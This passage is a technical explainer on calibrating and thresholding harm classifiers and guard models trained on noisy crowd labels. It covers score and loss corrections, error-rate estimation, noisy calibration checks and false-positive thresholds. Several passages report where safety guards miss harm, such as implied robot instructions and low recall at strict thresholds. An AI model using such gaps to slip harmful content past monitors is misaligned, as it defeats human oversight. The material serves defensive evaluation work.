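For *t* = 0.5 the second term is zero, so one threshold works for every text. For *t* = 0.9 the right threshold is 0.82 where 10% of labels are wrong and 0.66 where 30% are. A developer who wants to block only near-certain harm must therefore know the error rate for each kind of text.

They prove that the ranking survives some kinds of varying noise. The main condition is that workers make the most mistakes on borderline texts and the fewest on clear ones. The gap between *m* and *f* also mustn't grow as texts become more likely to be harmful. The main condition fits an ambiguous joke reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the dry chemistry text, which is clear to a chemist but not to most workers.

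### Correcting the scores after training

If the developer knows *m* and *f*, the simplest remedy is to solve the formula for the true probability:

$$\text{true-label probability} = \frac{\text{score} - f}{1-m-f}$$

In the first example, a score of 0.722 becomes (0.722 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.9. The developer can get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold from its intended value *t* to *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*t*. Temperature scaling can't replace either method, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, while the correction has to turn 0.41 into 0.5.

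Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, use a shorter version that only subtracts the false-alarm rate from the "harmful" score and the miss rate from the "benign" score. For the same text, this gives 0.702 for "harmful" and 0.078 for "benign". These scores are enough to pick a class, since dividing both by 0.78 wouldn't change which is larger, but they aren't enough for applying a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the safeguard would let the text through, although its true probability of being harmful is 0.9.

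The correction also assumes that the scores match the observed-label probabilities. If an overconfident network gives a text 0.95, for example, the formula produces an impossible probability of 1.19. Early stopping and temperature scaling on crowd labels are therefore still useful before the correction, because they bring the scores closer to the observed-label probabilities. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the calibration step itself, mainly for medical images, where experts often disagree about the right label.

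### Building the error rates into the loss

Another approach corrects for the errors during training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to do this, forward and backward correction.

In forward correction, the network's output *s* estimates the true probability. Before computing the loss, the training program converts *s* into the label frequency it implies, which is 0.02 + 0.78*s* in the example, and compares that with the worker's label. Suppose the network gives a text 0.99 and a worker labels it benign. The ordinary log loss is 4.61, which lowers the score sharply. The converted score is 0.792 and its loss is only 1.57, because a benign label is not very surprising when workers miss a fifth of all harm. Averaged over many labels, this loss is lowest when *s* equals the true probability, so the operator can use the output as it is.

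Backward correction keeps the output and changes the loss, so that its average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on true ones. Schultheis and Babbar (2021), in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels*, work out the case without false alarms. They have in mind tasks such as tagging encyclopedia articles, where nobody can check every possible tag. The loss for a text labelled benign stays the same, and for one labelled harmful it becomes

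$$\frac{-\ln s + m \ln(1-s)}{1-m}$$

With *m* = 0.2, each "harmful" label counts as 1.25 harmful texts, which makes up for the harmful texts that workers missed. The second term subtracts the extra 0.25 from the benign count.

The corrected loss has no lower limit. It is −1.73 at *s* = 0.999 and keeps falling as *s* approaches 1, so a network that memorises "harmful" labels can keep lowering its loss indefinitely. It also varies more from sample to sample than the uncorrected loss. In Schultheis and Babbar's experiments, training on noisy labels generally needed stronger penalties on large weights, and for some of the more complicated losses the uncorrected version worked better. But they point out that the uncorrected loss gives wrong results even with unlimited data.

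van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, extend backward correction to any noise process that is mathematically reversible, and calculate its cost in data. If the loss simply counts errors, their guarantee requires about 1.6 times as many labels at *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.02 as with clean labels. At the 60% miss rate for coded threats it requires about 6.7 times as many, and the number grows without limit as *m* + *f* approaches 1.

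Neither correction prevents memorisation. When Feng and colleagues used forward correction with the exact error rates, accuracy on image datasets peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training. In their analysis of a network that has memorised everything, every prediction has a confidence of 1, and the ECE equals the error rate. *Label Noise* (2023) therefore proposes a floor for the training loss. If a text is certainly harmful and workers miss 20% of such texts, no classifier can get an average log loss below 0.50 on new labels, so a lower loss on the training labels is a sign of memorisation.

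Feng and colleagues combined forward correction on top of a frozen pretrained network with training on blends of two images. On CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, this reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for plain forward correction. But on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, it reached only 61.9%, while ordinary training without correction reached 69.0%.

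### Estimating the error rates

All these corrections need *m* and *f*, which usually can't be estimated from crowd labels alone. If 41% of the labels for some kind of text are "harmful", the true probability could be 0.41 with perfect workers, 0.5 with the rates in the first example, or 0.91 if workers miss 55% of harm. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems even the best yes-or-no decision can't be determined without the rates. One exception is when the two classes are equally common, which is far from true for a safeguard that looks for rare harm.

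Developers can get around this by assuming that some texts are certainly harmful and others certainly benign. The highest score should then be 1 − *m* and the lowest should be *f*. In the first example, scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.80 would give *f* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.20. This works only if the rates are the same for all texts and the network hasn't become overconfident. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* reports that estimated rates usually worked well, but that in one test with 100 classes, heavy noise and only 500 images per class, poor estimates removed most of the benefit.

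An error in the estimates moves the threshold. Suppose the true rates are still *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.02, and the developer wants to block texts with a true probability above 0.80 and escalate those above 0.05. Different estimates lead to these actual standards:

| Estimated *m* | Estimated *f* | Blocks above | Escalates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
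| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.044 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.026 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.087 |

The blocking threshold depends mostly on the miss rate, and the escalation threshold mostly on the false-alarm rate. Underestimating the miss rate can disable a strict filter. A developer who believes that *m* is 0.10 and wants to block only above 0.95 will set the threshold at 0.856, a score that no text can reach.

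Correcting scores with an average error rate can mislead, even if the average is correct, when the rates differ between groups. For an even mix of plain and coded threats, the average is 32.5%. Correcting with that figure gives a score of 0.58 to a coded message that is certainly a threat and 0.71 to a plain message with an even chance of being harmless, so the two are still ranked in the wrong order.

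In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained classifiers on online comments. They kept human labels for 46,232 comments and used a neural network's predictions as noisy labels for another 878,620. The noisy labels were less accurate for some identity groups than for others. One classifier used loss correction with fixed error rates, estimated from the human-labelled comments.

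After further training on the human labels, all the methods ranked comments almost equally well. Even the classifier that had first treated all labels alike scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one in 94.9% of pairs. Every classifier also scored harmless comments that mention an identity group above other harmless comments in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. The human labels probably contributed to this bias, since a classifier trained only on them was nearly as biased. Nanda and colleagues looked mainly at ranking, so their results don't show whether the correction made the scores better calibrated.

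## Calibration checks on held-out labels that are themselves noisy

The held-out set usually comes from the same labelled data as the training set, so the same workers labelled both. A calibration check on this set compares the classifier's scores with how often workers choose "harmful". If the workers miss a fifth of all harm, scores that are a fifth too low pass the check.

### A perfect model that fails the check

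In a hypothetical held-out set of 1,000 texts, half are harmful and half benign, and careful experts would be certain about every one. Workers miss 20% of the harmful texts (*m* = 0.2) and wrongly flag 2% of the benign ones (*f* = 0.02), so they choose "harmful" for 400 of the 500 harmful texts and 10 of the 500 benign ones. One model reproduces these frequencies exactly, scoring each harmful text 0.8 and each benign text 0.02. Another gives every text its true probability of being harmful, which is 1 or 0.

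| | Score for harmful texts | Score for benign texts | ECE on crowd labels | ECE on trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the crowd | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

Against trusted labels, the first model's scores are 0.20 too low for half of the texts and 0.02 too high for the other half, an average gap of 0.11. The perfect model has gaps of the same size against the crowd labels. A developer who has only crowd labels and chooses the model with the lower ECE will therefore choose the first model over the perfect one.

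Recalibrating on these labels can also damage a good model. Suppose a model gives the harmful texts 0.999 and the benign ones 0.001, and its verdicts match 89% of the crowd labels. Temperature scaling then sets the temperature to about 3.3, and the scores move to 0.89 and 0.11. An operator who blocks texts scoring above 0.9 now catches none of the harmful texts, though the same threshold caught all of them before. The ECE that Guo and colleagues use, which compares confidence with accuracy, falls to zero on the crowd labels because every verdict now has a confidence of 0.89 and 89% of them match. The version of ECE for harm scores still shows a gap of 0.09 in each half.

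### Faults that the check still finds

A calibration check on held-out crowd labels detects anything that moves the scores away from the probability of the observed label. The most important such fault is overconfidence from memorising the training labels, which the check detects because the network can't have memorised labels it has never seen.

Suppose that 20% of held-out labels are wrong at random and that a network's verdicts have an average confidence of 0.99 but match only 70% of the labels. Even a perfect model would match only 80%, so the network must also be making mistakes. Its true accuracy is about 83%, so its confidence is about 16 percentage points too high. Measured against the noisy labels, the gap is 29 points, which overstates the overconfidence. A temperature chosen to close that whole gap would make the network underconfident.

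Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how longer training affected Laya, a text model with about 395 million weights that picks from named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. With 143 examples, training for 54 epochs instead of 4 raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.7% to 20.6%. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance. With 564 examples, training for 20 epochs instead of 4 raised the ECE from 5.3% to 13.1%. Khan and Misri hadn't corrupted any labels in these runs.

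### Calibration data from a corrupted file

Khan and Misri then studied what happens when the calibration data contain the same kind of errors as the training data. They started with 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled, and replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. The training software set aside a tenth of the corrupted file for fitting temperatures and trained on the rest for four epochs. The 1,065 test examples came from the same generator and kept their original labels.

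| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, with the most easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

The model was overconfident after training on the original labels and underconfident after training on any of the corrupted files. With 10% of labels replaced, accuracy and ECE looked normal, although average confidence had fallen by 11 points. ECE doesn't show this change because it is calculated from the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, not its sign. A developer can detect the change by also reporting average confidence minus accuracy.

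These figures come from a test on uncorrupted labels, which a developer with only the corrupted file wouldn't have. By a rough calculation, the model trained with 20% random errors would match about 68% of held-out labels with the same error rate. Its average confidence was 71%, so a check on those labels would have made it look 3 points overconfident when it was actually 12 points underconfident.

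The experiment can't separate the effect of training on wrong labels from the effect of fitting temperatures to them. It also used only one training run per corrupted file, and it didn't test early stopping because every run lasted four epochs. Khan and Misri add that their results provide no evidence about human labels, because people make errors that depend on the text. The shift is in the direction the theory predicts for random errors, but its size could be quite different for a harm classifier.

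### Correcting each bin instead of each label

A developer who knows the error rates can correct the check. When items are in bins by confidence, wrong labels distort the measured accuracy of each bin but not its average confidence. Penso therefore corrects only the accuracy. If there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability *r*, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured agreement} - r}{1-2r}$$

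With *r* = 0.2, a bin whose verdicts match 74% of the labels has a true accuracy of (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 90%. If the average confidence in that bin is also 90%, the model is calibrated there, although it would appear 16 points overconfident without the correction. The developer can make this correction without knowing which labels are wrong. For a harm score with different miss and false-alarm rates, the developer makes the same correction by applying the inverse of the score-shift formula to the share of "harmful" labels in each bin.

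Noisy temperature scaling uses the corrected accuracies to choose a temperature. It tries different values and keeps the one that brings average confidence closest to corrected accuracy across the bins. Penso tested it on three collections of medical images with three networks each. The networks had learned from clean labels, but 20% of the validation labels were wrong. These are the ECEs for the 50-layer network, measured on clean test labels:

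| Images | No calibration | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Skin lesions | 1.7% | 16.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

In eight of the nine combinations of network and image collection, ordinary temperature scaling fitted on noisy labels was worse than no calibration. The wrong labels made the networks look less accurate than they were, so the fitted temperatures were too high.

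Penso also trained networks on noisy labels. For colon tissue, training with 20% wrong labels lowered accuracy only from 85.3% to 84.5%, but ordinary temperature scaling on equally noisy validation labels raised the ECE from 3.4% to 12.5%. Random errors could average out during training, but in the validation labels they made the network look overconfident, so temperature scaling lowered its confidence too much.

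In these later experiments, Penso estimated the error rates from the training data. This worked poorly for the chest X-rays, more than 60% of which show no disease. With 5% of labels wrong, the correction gave an ECE of 12.9% using the estimated rates and about 4.3% using the true ones, compared with 5.7% for ordinary scaling. The estimates became good enough to help once Penso removed the healthy images. Penso attributes the failure to the lack of a reliable way to estimate error rates when one class dominates. Classes are far more imbalanced in ordinary chatbot traffic than in the X-rays.

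The correction also magnifies sampling error. In a bin of 100 items, a measured agreement of 74% has a standard error of 4.4 points. Dividing by 0.60 raises this to 7.3 points, so when the corrected accuracy is 90%, the true accuracy could easily be 83% or 97%.

Labels from several workers can help estimate the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) allows these rates to differ between workers and replaces each label with a number that averages 1 for harmful texts and 0 for benign ones. For a worker with *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.02, "harmful" becomes 1.26 and "benign" becomes −0.03.

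If the rates are unknown, the method estimates them from the combinations of labels that workers give. Three workers can label a text in eight ways, and the frequencies of these eight patterns are in principle enough to determine each worker's two error rates and the share of harmful texts, provided the workers make their errors independently and are right more often than chance. As with agreement rates, shared mistakes make the workers look more accurate than they are.

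### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a method for developers who have no clean labels and no estimate of the error rates. LWCal treats a held-out label as suspicious when it strongly contradicts the model. It computes the log loss of each held-out item and gives the item the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\text{loss} - \text{median loss})/\text{spread}}}$$

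but never less than 0.05. The spread measures how much the losses typically differ from their median. LWCal then fits isotonic regression, the rising step function that Jigsaw also used for Perspective API, with these weights.

Suppose the median loss is 0.20 and the spread is 0.15. A text that the model scores 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 if its label is "harmful" and 3.0 if its label is "benign". The "harmful" label gets a weight of 0.73 and the "benign" one gets 0.05. If workers label 80 of 100 such texts harmful, ordinary isotonic regression sets their score to about 0.80 and LWCal sets it to about 0.98.

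If all 100 texts are harmful, 0.98 is much closer to the truth. But if the workers are right and the model is wrong about 20 of them, LWCal has discarded most of the evidence of the model's mistakes. It can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an item that is hard for the model. Liu and colleagues chose gradual weights because deleting the items with the highest losses worked less well and could remove legitimate hard examples.

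They tested LWCal on nine small tabular datasets of 150 to 2,200 rows. They corrupted 10% to 40% of the training and calibration labels, trained random forests (which, like XGBoost, combine many decision trees), and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean test labels. Across all noise levels, the ECE averaged 0.188 without calibration, 0.147 with ordinary isotonic regression and 0.113 with LWCal. Isotonic regression on clean calibration labels reached 0.057, so LWCal achieved a little over half of the reduction possible with clean labels.

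(The main results table gives isotonic regression 0.113, the same as LWCal. The text gives 0.147, and so do the averages of two more detailed tables, so the 0.113 is probably a copying error.)

The benefit depended on the kind of label error. "Gated LWCal" in the table below is a more cautious version that moves back toward the original scores as more held-out labels disagree with the model's verdicts. It starts to do so at 29% disagreement and leaves the original scores unchanged at 41%.

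| Kind of label error | No calibration | Isotonic regression | LWCal | Gated LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both classes | 0.191 | 0.151 | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| Mostly missed positives | 0.185 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.132 |

When most of the label errors were missed positives, which is closer to what happens when workers overlook harm, LWCal did no better than ordinary isotonic regression, and its log loss was worse than with no calibration (0.450 against 0.428). The gated version did somewhat better on both measures. Liu and colleagues explain that one-sided errors change how common positives appear to be in the calibration data.

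If the model has learned the workers' mistakes, LWCal can also give wrong labels more weight than right ones. In the earlier example, workers miss 60% of coded threats, so a model trained on their labels gives a score of 0.40 to a text that is certainly a coded threat. The loss on that text is 0.51 with a "benign" label and 0.92 with a "harmful" one, and LWCal gives more weight to labels with lower loss.

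Hard items were also a problem in the experiments, where LWCal raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.166 on an artificial dataset with many weakly informative features. Across all the datasets, it improved calibration for the rarer class, which would be the harmful one in most traffic, but it improved the common class more, so the calibration gap between the classes widened. When 40% of labels were wrong, LWCal was slightly worse than no calibration. Liu and colleagues advise auditing the labels before setting a new threshold in such cases.

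### Majority votes and real disagreement

The corrections so far assume that each text has a true label and that workers sometimes get it wrong. For offensive language, the operator may instead want to know what share of readers would object. Majority votes are then a poor basis for calibration, even if no worker has made a mistake.

Suppose 80% of readers would call a joke offensive. A majority of five randomly chosen workers will call it offensive 94% of the time, so a classifier calibrated on majority labels gives such jokes a score of 0.94, even though one reader in five wouldn't call them offensive. If 60% of readers would call a joke offensive, the score is 0.68.

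The choice of reference labels can reverse which model looks better calibrated. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared a language model trained on majority labels with one trained on vote shares. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Against majority labels, the model trained on majority labels had the lower ECE, 0.036 compared with 0.098. Against the vote shares of all 100 people, the model trained on vote shares had the lower error on a similar measure, 0.031 compared with 0.090.

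Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures to majority labels and, separately, to vote shares. The tests used three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI and three image networks on photographs with about 51 labels each. The temperature fitted to vote shares was higher in all nine cases and predicted the vote shares of new items better. Brier scores improved by an average of 0.079 for language and only 0.003 for images, where people rarely disagree. Isotonic regression gave a similar result.

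The language figure may be too high. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperatures on a separate validation set, but fitted the other temperatures on half of the items with vote shares and tested on the other half. ChaosNLI's items are unusually ambiguous, so some of the improvement may come from fitting on items similar to the test items. The models were also right only 50–53% of the time on one part of ChaosNLI.

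Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied labels much closer to those of a harm classifier. Five crowd workers rated the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments, using a guide with examples. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis. Bisharat and colleagues trained a classifier on the most common label for each comment and then tried to bring its predictions closer to the workers' vote shares:

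| Method | Brier score against vote shares |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.294 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| More flexible map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| The same map, after training on vote shares | 0.137 |

Even a perfect model would score about 0.069 here, because five votes are a small sample of opinion. Most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence, and majority labels were enough for that. Using vote shares added a smaller gain. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, fitting a map to vote shares was no better than ordinary temperature scaling.

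A map fitted to one worker's label per comment did as well as one fitted to all five (both had a Brier score of 0.146). If 60% of workers call a certain kind of comment severe, about 60% of single labels for such comments will be "severe", and a map with only 12 numbers can learn this from the whole collection. A majority vote would exaggerate the 60%. Developers who want to predict reader opinion should therefore keep the individual labels even if they also compute a majority.

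A classifier can be well calibrated on average without identifying the comments that divide people. The correlation between the classifier's confidence and the workers' disagreement was only about 0.12, and calibration hardly changed that. The study also doesn't test the decision that matters most for many safeguards, whether a comment is cyberbullying at all. It includes only comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying, and ignores any votes for "not cyberbullying" when it computes the vote shares.

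More labels per item help when the classifier has to learn which texts are disputed. Kohli found that three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement that 100 annotators gave in matching vote shares, but only 51% of the improvement in recognising ambiguous items. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94% and 89%. An exploratory test on safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern.

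The kind of label can also affect early stopping. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on ChaosNLI, politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. Validation loss began to rise earlier with majority labels than with vote shares. Training on vote shares also brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution (Kullback–Leibler divergence was 32% lower on average) without reducing accuracy. The loss may rise sooner with majority labels because they give all the weight to one side of a close vote and penalise a model heavily for choosing the other.

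Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target. That is reasonable for politeness, but a classifier that enforces a misuse policy needs to be calibrated to the experts' answer.

### Leaving disputed texts to people

A safeguard can also decide which texts to escalate by predicting the crowd's opinion. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a hate speech classifier on majority labels. They then trained small models to imitate individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, and combined the models' predictions into an estimate of how a crowd would vote. The system abstains if the classifier's probabilities are far from that estimate. The best versions are also more likely to abstain when the classifier is unsure.

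Khurana and colleagues compared this with the simpler rule of abstaining when the classifier's confidence is low. Each rule's accuracy depends on how many texts the classifier has to decide, so they averaged accuracy over a range of these amounts. On texts like those in the training data, the average was 92.9% with the crowd estimate and 93.0% with confidence alone. The crowd estimate did better on three other hate speech datasets. The largest difference was on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, where the averages were 72.6% and 57.0%. But Khurana and colleagues report results for the group of annotators that worked best on each of these three datasets, so the gains are probably smaller for a developer who has to choose the annotators beforehand.

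The method can catch a classifier that is confident about a text on which people would disagree. It helps much less when the classifier and the crowd make the same mistake, as they would with the dry chemistry text, because the system is then unlikely to abstain.

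## Setting a blocking threshold at a low false-positive rate

Many operators set the threshold by a target false-positive rate instead of a probability. They decide that the safeguard may block, say, 1% of benign messages, then find the score that gives this rate. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does require a set of benign texts, and most developers only have texts that the crowd labelled benign.

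### Reading the threshold off the benign scores

The developer scores 10,000 held-out items labelled benign, sorts them from highest to lowest and puts the threshold just below the 100th score. The safeguard then flags 100 of the items, or 1%. Temperature scaling would change the threshold, but not which 100 items score highest.

Miscalibration among the highest-scoring items has little effect on the ECE. If the scores of the top 1% of items were 0.50 too high on average, they would add only 0.005 to it.

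Recall can depend heavily on where the threshold is set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set a guard model's threshold on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured recall on 105 harmful requests that the chatbot had answered. Recall was 62% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 24% at 1% and zero at 0.1%.

A small benign set makes the threshold unreliable. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of guard models that screen instructions to robots, set each threshold to flag one of 71 benign instructions, or 1.4%. Such a threshold depends on the one or two highest benign scores. If it equals the highest score, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere between almost zero and 5%. The study accounted for this by also resampling the benign set when calculating its margins of uncertainty.

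A developer can build in a safety margin. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, describe a standard rule that keeps the true error rate below a target α except with a small probability δ. For a target of 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the rule lets only about 83 of 10,000 benign items score above the threshold, instead of 100. It needs at least

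$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

items, which comes to 299 in this case. The calculation assumes that every one of them is benign.

### Harmful items in the benign set

Suppose a developer collects 10,800 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Workers miss 200 of the harmful texts and raise no false alarms, so they label 10,000 texts "benign", including those 200. Suppose also that the classifier scores practically every harmful text above every truly benign one.

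The developer now looks for the threshold that flags 100 of the 10,000 texts. The 200 harmful texts have the 200 highest scores, so all 100 flagged texts are harmful and the true false-positive rate is close to zero. The threshold is the median score of the harmful texts that workers missed. If workers missed them at random, they resemble the other harmful texts, and about half of all harmful texts score below the threshold.

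| | Threshold set on crowd labels | Threshold set on trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled "benign" that it flags | 100 of 10,000 | 298 of 10,000 |
| Truly benign items that it flags | 0 of 9,800 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Harmful items that it flags | 500 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Measured against the crowd labels, the false-positive rate appears to be exactly 1%, as intended, but the safeguard flags only 400 of the 800 texts that workers labelled harmful. This makes the classifier look weak, and a developer could spend months trying to improve it even though it already separates the two classes almost perfectly.

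Let *c* be the share of "benign" items that are truly harmful. If the missed harm is typical, then

$$\text{measured false-positive rate} = (1-c) \times \text{true false-positive rate} + c \times \text{recall}$$

The true false-positive rate can't be negative, so no classifier's recall can exceed the measured rate divided by *c*.

| Share of "benign" items that are harmful | Highest possible recall at 1% | at 0.1% | at 0.01% |
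|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 11% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

If one message in 1,000 in ordinary traffic is harmful and workers miss a fifth of the harmful ones, about 0.02% of the messages labelled benign are actually harmful. This hardly matters when the target false-positive rate is 1%. In a collection like BeaverTails, where about 55% of items are harmful, the share is about 11% if workers miss one harmful item in ten. Using the items labelled benign in such a collection to set a strict threshold could disable the safeguard.

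Most classifiers separate the classes less cleanly, so the effect is smaller. Yao and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Their example concerns a serious class, such as a disease, that a test must rarely miss, but the same calculation applies to benign texts that a filter must rarely block. If 15% of the items labelled benign are harmful, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on those labels has a true false-positive rate of only 0.6% and a recall of 30%, compared with 64% if the labels were clean.

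Real data show the same pattern. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) tested methods for detecting images that don't belong in a collection. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate using supposedly normal photographs that included a known share of foreign images, and averaged the results over six datasets.

| Share of foreign images | True false-positive rate | Detections with a clean set, relative to the contaminated one |
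|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times as many |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times as many |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times as many |

### When workers miss mainly subtle harm

If workers overlook coded threats, a classifier trained on their labels gives those threats low scores. In the extreme case, the 200 missed texts score like benign ones. Of the 100 texts labelled benign that the threshold flags, only about two are missed threats, and the other 98 are benign. The true false-positive rate is 1%, as intended, and the safeguard can catch all 800 obvious cases.

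The classifier misses 198 of the 200 subtle harmful texts. Its true recall is about 80%, but its recall measured on the crowd's labels is 100%, because the crowd didn't label the subtle texts as harmful. When the crowd and the classifier miss the same texts, the classifier looks perfect and the threshold stays where it should be. If the crowd missed harmful texts at random instead, the threshold would be set too high and the classifier would look weak.

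Most cases probably lie between these extremes, with subtle harm scoring above most benign texts but below obvious harm. The threshold may then still be the median score of the missed texts, but most of the obvious harm scores above it. If 95% of the obvious cases do, the safeguard catches 760 of them and 100 of the subtle ones, for a recall of 86%.

Lowering the threshold catches some of the subtle harm that a stricter one misses, but it also flags more harmless instructions. In the robot study, Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 51 harmless control instructions at the threshold set on the 71 benign ones. But when the harm was only implied, the robot completed the task without being flagged in 75% of the runs. At a lower threshold, which flagged seven of the 71 benign instructions (9.9%), that share ranged from 13% to 62% across guards, and some guards flagged up to 13 of the 51 controls.

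Harmful texts mislabelled as benign could score lower than texts that really are benign. Bashari and colleagues point out that the true false-positive rate can then exceed the target. The excess is small if few texts are mislabelled. For example, a threshold with a 1% target might flag 100 of 10,000 texts labelled benign, of which 200 are actually harmful. If all 200 had very low scores, the 100 flagged texts would all come from the 9,800 benign ones, giving a true rate of 1.02%.

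### When workers label benign items harmful

When workers mistakenly flag a harmless text, it drops out of the benign set. If these mistakes are random, the remaining texts are still a fair sample of benign texts and the threshold hardly moves. But workers are more likely to flag harmless texts that look alarming, such as a novelist's question about poisons, and a classifier tends to give the same texts high scores.

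Suppose workers label 200 of 10,000 truly benign texts harmful, and the classifier gives those same 200 its highest scores. The developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98 texts. In use, the classifier also flags texts like the 200 mislabeled ones, so it blocks 298 of every 10,000 benign texts, almost three times the intended rate.

Bashari and colleagues produced a similar error when they tried to clean their contaminated sets by deleting the highest-scoring images without looking at them. They deleted as many images as there were foreign ones, but some of the deleted images were normal. At a target of 1%, the actual false-positive rate rose to 1.7% with 1% contamination and to 3.6% with 5% contamination. A developer takes the same risk by using the classifier's own scores to discard "obvious labelling mistakes".

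### Correcting the threshold

Yao and colleagues show how to estimate the true false-positive rate from crowd labels if the developer knows how many labels are wrong. In the terms used here, with *d* as the share of "harmful" items that are truly benign,

$$\text{true rate} = B - \frac{c}{1-c-d}\,(H-B)$$

where *B* and *H* are the shares of "benign" and "harmful" items that the threshold flags. In the example with 200 missed texts, *B* is 0.01, *H* is 0.50, *c* is 0.02 and *d* is zero. The formula gives 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, which is correct. The developer can then lower the threshold until the estimated true rate reaches 1%, which happens when it flags 298 of the 10,000 "benign" items.

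Estimates of *c* and *d* that are right on average aren't good enough. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, such estimates didn't give a high probability of keeping the error below the target, because overestimating the noise makes the correction too large. They recommend using low estimates from people who know the field, which leaves the corrected threshold somewhat too strict but still better than the uncorrected one.

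The formula also assumes that harmful texts the workers missed get scores similar to those of other harmful texts. If the workers missed only texts that score like benign ones, the uncorrected threshold was already right. The correction would still move it until it flagged about 3% of the items labeled benign, and the true false-positive rate would also be about 3%.

Rechecking the highest-scoring items avoids this assumption. Bashari and colleagues labeled the 50 "normal" images with the highest scores and removed only the foreign ones. With 3% contamination, this produced 1.52 times as many detections as using the contaminated set, close to the 1.55 times possible with a clean set, and the false-positive rate stayed at the 1% target. With 5% contamination, it recovered less of the possible gain, reaching 1.79 times as many detections out of a possible 1.96. Labeling 50 randomly chosen images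 instead, and setting the threshold on those alone, detected nothing because 50 images are too few to set a threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

In the example with 10,000 items, an expert who reread the 100 flagged texts would find all of them harmful. This would reveal the problem, but the expert would need to read about 200 more texts to find the right threshold.

### Guard models near the threshold

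Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on user prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbot responses, for MD-Judge. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another, so a score of 0.9 corresponded to different levels of accuracy on different benchmarks.

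Temperature scaling helped little when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on a small benchmark and applied it to all the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

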